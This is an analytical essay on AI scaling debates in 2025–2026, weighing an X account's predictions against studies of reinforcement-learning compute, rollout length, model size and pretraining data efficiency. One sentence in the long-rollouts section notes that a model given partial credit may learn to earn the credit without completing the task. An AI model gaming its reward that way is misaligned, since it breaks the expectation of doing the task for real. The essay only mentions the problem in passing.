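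Gemini had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. That version is long but easy, because the same steps repeat: two pairs row over and one pair rows back. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. A puzzle's length is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and the failure Apple reported at three pairs was specific to particular models.

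When someone on X concluded from the thread that Apple's paper made no sense, the account replied, "It doesn't, hope that helps." That was too harsh. The paper documented a real weakness in the reasoning models of early 2025, including the falling effort that the account also saw. But the paper was wrong to call the weakness fundamental after testing a handful of models on four puzzles, one of which was partly broken.

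### What more reinforcement learning buys

Toby Ord's October 2025 estimate of what the newer kinds of scaling cost was much more pessimistic than the account's apparent view of compute that January.

He started from the slopes of the two straight lines in OpenAI's graphs for o1. A hundred times more test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold step. A hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per step. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take

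60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.6 steps

which is about 4,300 times the compute. A chart for o3 gave a slightly flatter slope, from 26% to 88% over four steps, and Ord's rule of thumb is 10,000 times. Because the RL slope is about half as steep, ten times more RL is worth only about √10, or roughly three, times more test-time compute.

RL was an efficient way to improve models at first, because labs had used so little compute on it. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 raised RL from 1% of the pretraining compute to 10%, which added about 9% to total training compute. Getting the same gain from longer answers would have tripled the cost of every query. RL loses this advantage once it uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4. Another tenfold increase in RL then raises total training compute from 2 times the pretraining compute to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase.

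Ord also estimated that RL alone would need about a million times more compute to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. This is his least reliable number because it combines the slopes above with a separate estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth 1,000 times more test-time compute, so errors in either one multiply.

Some readers objected that xAI's chart had no numbers, and that labs could have better RL methods they keep private. Others doubted Ord's premise that returns to pretraining had fallen much. His slopes also come mainly from one mathematics exam and one company's models. RL teaches a model to think for longer as well as to think better, so the two curves partly measure the same thing.

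The objection about methods has the best evidence behind it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted each run with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a B of about 0.3, while a B of 1 would give a factor of only 16. His number therefore depends on the recipe and the test, and a better recipe could lower it a lot.

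The recipes also had different ceilings. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Changes such as the order of the training problems mostly affected how quickly a run reached its ceiling. But every recipe had a ceiling, so for a fixed model and fixed training data, more RL eventually adds almost nothing. In that respect, the study's results are less encouraging than Ord's straight lines.

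The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted predicted well over the range they tested. One fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run matched the next 50,000. But that is only a doubling of compute, and the argument is about factors of 10,000.

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that early results from a training run may not show whether gains will continue or level off. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and found that a straight line and an S-curve fitted the results about equally well. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the version trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics, so a lab can't assume that gains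 on its training problems will carry over to other work.

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. On mathematics tests, RL usually raised the share of problems the model solved on the first try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, the first share rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the second from 34% to 51%. According to their mathematical analysis, RL could produce both patterns by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has. If RL mostly does this, the quality of the base model should limit what RL can achieve.

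Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and that the link became more regular as RL compute increased. This supports the account's view that size still matters better than o1's win at a word game does, at least where a larger model reaches a lower loss. Pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling on what RL could achieve, but Shen and colleagues could estimate that ceiling reliably only for models with 20 million parameters, which are far smaller than commercial models.

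## Longer reinforcement learning and larger models in 2026

If the quality of the base model limits what RL can achieve, a lab has to decide how to divide its compute between pretraining and RL. Lisan al Gaib made claims about both in 2026, but began the year by criticizing test-time compute. On 6 January the account complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then a month old, thought for too long, too slowly and at too high a price.

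Those faults are connected, because a model writes its reasoning tokens one after another and customers pay for them at the output price. Longer reasoning therefore means a longer wait and a higher bill. OpenAI had also raised the output price to $14 per million tokens, 40% more than for GPT-5.1. If a model costs 40% more per token and writes 50% more tokens, each answer costs 2.1 times as much. The complaint was about value for money, so longer thinking may still have improved the answers.

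The account also published forecasts that month, which survive only second-hand in *The biography*, an unsigned profile. According to the profile, they covered AGI in coding and mathematics, multi-agent systems, the saturation of benchmarks and the prospects of individual labs. The account also reviewed its predictions for 2025 and conceded that its forecast of a lab declaring AGI was basically a miss. It later wrote "Lisan failed" about a forecast for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles that o3 had tackled. The account deserves credit for acknowledging its errors in public, but neither of these errors concerns the return on pretraining or RL.

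### Longer rollouts

On 9 June, Lisan al Gaib wrote that "EVERYTHING is downstream of longer RL rollouts". A rollout in competition mathematics may be a few thousand tokens of reasoning and an answer, while one in software work can last for hours as the model reads and edits files, runs tests and fixes its mistakes.

The claim depends on the assumption that training on such tasks forces a model to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes, and that these skills carry over to tasks it never trained on. Patel and Kourabi (2025) made a similar argument a year earlier in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They described web search, running code and other skills as "downstream" of the ability to plan, reason and operate for a long time.

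Long tasks might teach this because small errors add up, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair an error will finish a 500-step task in about 0.7% of its attempts. Halving the error rate, to 99.5% accuracy per step, raises that to 8%, so the model succeeds about twelve times as often. On a five-step task, the same improvement would only raise success from 95% to 97.5%, so RL on short tasks rewards gains in reliability much less.

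The same arithmetic makes long tasks hard to learn from. If every attempt fails, RL has no successful attempt to reinforce. A lab may need hundreds of long rollouts to see one success, and a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about thousands of decisions. Labs can give partial credit, such as for each test a program passes, but a model may then learn to earn the credit without completing the task.

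Longer rollouts also use more compute. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, n, the total cost grows as n², so

n ∝ √C

and a hundred times the compute pays for only ten times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of n, each tenfold increase in compute then adds half as much as it would with rollouts of fixed length. That is roughly the ratio Ord found between the returns to RL and to test-time compute, although the argument needs several rough assumptions to get there.

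*Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*, a paper from May 2026, measures the cost on artificial logic puzzles. The researchers varied the depth of the proof, D, and the richness of the logic, from bare "if-then" rules up to statements with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". The RL compute needed, T, followed

T ∝ D^γ

with γ rising from 1.04 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice the compute in the first case and six times in the second. Training on richer logic also produced larger gains on ordinary tests of mathematics and reasoning. This supports the idea that skills carry over, but it also means that the content of the training tasks matters and not just their length.

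The RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues support the account more directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a summary from DAIR.AI's academy, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt raised the ceiling on its performance but made early training less efficient. A lab that judged long attempts by a short training run might wrongly reject them.

OpenAI's products are a larger but less controlled test. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that RL and other post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. If that is right, RL can sustain a company's progress for quite a while without a new base model. This doesn't show how much longer rollouts contributed, because more rollouts, new tasks and better methods would also raise scores.

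In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) gives a reason to doubt how far the skills carry over. He describes companies that build RL environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel, and argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves. Labs might buy the environments anyway, because direct practice is quicker than waiting for skills to carry over from other tasks. But the size of the trade suggests that training on one kind of long task doesn't yet reliably prepare a model for another, and that "EVERYTHING" is therefore too strong.

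### A model of 15 to 20 trillion parameters

On 12 June, the account predicted that OpenAI would overtake Anthropic within months with a model of 15 to 20 trillion parameters, about three times Lambert's guess for GPT-4.5. Teortaxes, another commentator on X, raised objections about the hardware.

The hardware matters because a model runs efficiently when all its parameters fit in the memory of one group of chips connected by very fast links. As long as the model fits, extra total parameters add little to the price of a token, since a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them at a time. If the model needs a second group, the slower links between groups slow it down.

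OpenAI was waiting for Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which link 72 chips and hold roughly 14 terabytes of fast memory in the first version and 20 in the next. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* contrasts them with Google's Ironwood chips, which are available to Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hold 50 terabytes in their smallest groups. At one byte per parameter, the model the account predicted would need 15 to 20 terabytes, plus room for the text of users' conversations. That is too much for the first rack and a very tight fit at best for the second. At half a byte per parameter, it would need only 7.5 to 10 terabytes and fit on either, at some risk to quality. The hardware therefore made the prediction bold but didn't rule it out.

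Nesov did not expect OpenAI to have enough of these racks to serve a large model widely until mid to late 2026. He thought a larger model could come out well before that, but with a high price or tight limits on use.

A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* uses the same reasoning to guess the size of existing models. Claude Opus 4 probably ran on racks with 6 terabytes of memory, so the commenter guesses that it has 3 trillion parameters. The commenter guesses 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos, which plausibly runs on Google's chips. At two bytes of memory per parameter, as in the Opus estimate, a model for OpenAI's racks would have 7 to 10 trillion parameters, well below the account's range.

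OpenAI did release a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and followed it in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. It has not published a parameter count for either. In *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), published on 10 August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeated a leaker's claim that Astra has 10 trillion parameters and that OpenAI planned a still larger pretraining run, code-named Doug, for the end of the year. If the leak is right, the account's figure was 1.5 to 2 times Astra's actual size, though it could still be right for Doug.

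Outside estimates of model size are hardly more reliable than leaks. One method, based on how many obscure facts a model knows, gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Many of the hardest questions were ambiguous, and a few had wrong answers in the key. Correcting for some of these faults lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with very wide error bars.

The other half of the prediction, that OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, is easier to judge. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both among the strongest public models, which is closer to a draw.

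On 17 June, five days after predicting a larger model from OpenAI, the account doubted that a rival's 10-trillion-parameter model was near. These views seem inconsistent, but who can build such a model soon depends partly on whether a lab must test its approach in smaller training runs before each larger one. The account discussed this question with Elie Bakouch, a researcher known for training small open models at Hugging Face.

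One argument for going step by step is that some faults appear only at scale. A learning rate that suits a small model can make a large one unstable, and a lab that discovers this halfway through its biggest run has wasted months. But small experiments can often predict good settings for much larger runs, which is an argument against going step by step. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) report in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that their rule for choosing such settings stayed close to optimal at 16 times the compute used to fit it.

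The smaller runs take little compute. If each uses a tenth of the compute of the next, all of them together add about 11% to the compute used by the final run. Their main drawback is the time they take, because researchers have to finish and study one before they start another. If the intermediate steps are necessary, OpenAI had a head start from training GPT-4.5, and Lisan al Gaib could expect a huge model from OpenAI and doubt one from a less experienced lab without contradiction.

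### A change of emphasis

The posts look more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind. In May 2025 the account concluded from LisanBench that size still matters. On 9 June 2026 it attributed everything to longer rollouts, but within a week it predicted that a giant model would put OpenAI ahead and discussed what a model gains from size that later training can't provide. Taken literally, the 9 June post contradicts the others, but it was more likely an exaggeration than a considered view that pretraining had stopped mattering.

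The January complaint about GPT-5.2 doesn't conflict with the enthusiasm for long rollouts either. Training rollouts are long because the tasks are long, and a model that learned from them could still answer an easy question briefly. No dated post after June 2026, and no known article on the account's Substack, gives its view on pretraining, RL or test-time compute, so that view may have changed since.

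### Pretraining gains since late 2025

The case for larger models had become stronger by the time of these posts. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited its gains to better pretraining and post-training. He called the jump from Gemini 2.5 as big as any the team had seen and added, "No walls in sight!" According to Google's model card, Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model, so Google had done a new pretraining run. 凤凰网 reports that the release persuaded Altman to replace OpenAI's ageing base model.

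If Vinyals's post is accurate, it is good evidence that pretraining could still produce large gains, but he was an executive writing on launch day. The post is poor evidence about scale, because better pretraining can come from cleaner data or a better architecture as well as more compute, and Google published neither the compute nor a loss curve.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google credited more compute and more organizational investment. It didn't say how much of the compute went into pretraining and how much into RL, and organizational investment could cover almost anything. Google was also arguing that AI had not significantly sped up its research, so it needed some other explanation for the high score.

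*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the gains from better data and better model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of the two. By 2025, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, meaning that a model trained on the older text would need 12 times the compute to do as well. Better model recipes had made training 3.7 times as efficient, so the total gain is about 44 times if the two gains multiply.

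That is more than the tenfold increase in compute behind GPT-4.5, so a new model can be much better than an old one without any increase in scale. Most of Gemini 3's improvement might come from data. The finding isn't evidence against scale, though, because measuring progress as equivalent compute only makes sense if more compute still improves the model.

The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOPs, one 25-millionth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Some changes in model design may help only in large runs, which would shift the split towards models. Patel and Han also scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different training texts aren't comparable. They acknowledge that this made the results noisier.

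Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that OpenAI never published for GPT-4.5. Magic, a startup building coding models, trained a series of models with one recipe, each using roughly ten times the compute of the last. It then measured their loss on unseen text in bits per byte, where lower is better. This unit allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

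| Model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, about 10^21 FLOPs | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic, about 10^22 FLOPs | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic, about 10^23 FLOPs | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, about 10^24 FLOPs | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (base) | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

The recipe let Magic roughly match DeepSeek's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. The compute advantage varies with the text, from 45 times on research papers to 127 times on mathematics.

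Loss also fell with every increase in compute, but on all three kinds of text the last increase lowered it by less than half as much as the one before. Under the Chinchilla fit, the last drop would have been only about 29% smaller than the previous one. The spacing of the runs may explain part of the difference, because Magic labels them by order of magnitude and the steps may not be exactly tenfold. There are only four runs, all far smaller than GPT-4.5's, which is too little evidence to conclude that pretraining is hitting a wall.

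These runs had plenty of text for their size. Vegesna and colleagues studied what happens when the supply of text is fixed and a lab has to use it repeatedly. Leaving out a term for combining several models, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of passes through them. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The penalty is zero on a single pass and grows with repetition and model size.

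Vegesna and colleagues controlled overfitting mainly with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. They also averaged the predictions of several models. With both methods, loss kept falling and the best total number of parameters kept growing as they added compute, even though the text stayed the same. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters. Vegesna and colleagues' law gives about 7,000 times as many at 10^29 FLOPs, counting the parameters of all the models together.

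This gives a lab that is running out of text a reason to build much larger models, and OpenAI's staff had described such a shortage since GPT-4.5. But 10^29 FLOPs is about 400 times the estimated compute for GPT-4.5, so the recommendation extrapolates far beyond any run a lab has tried.
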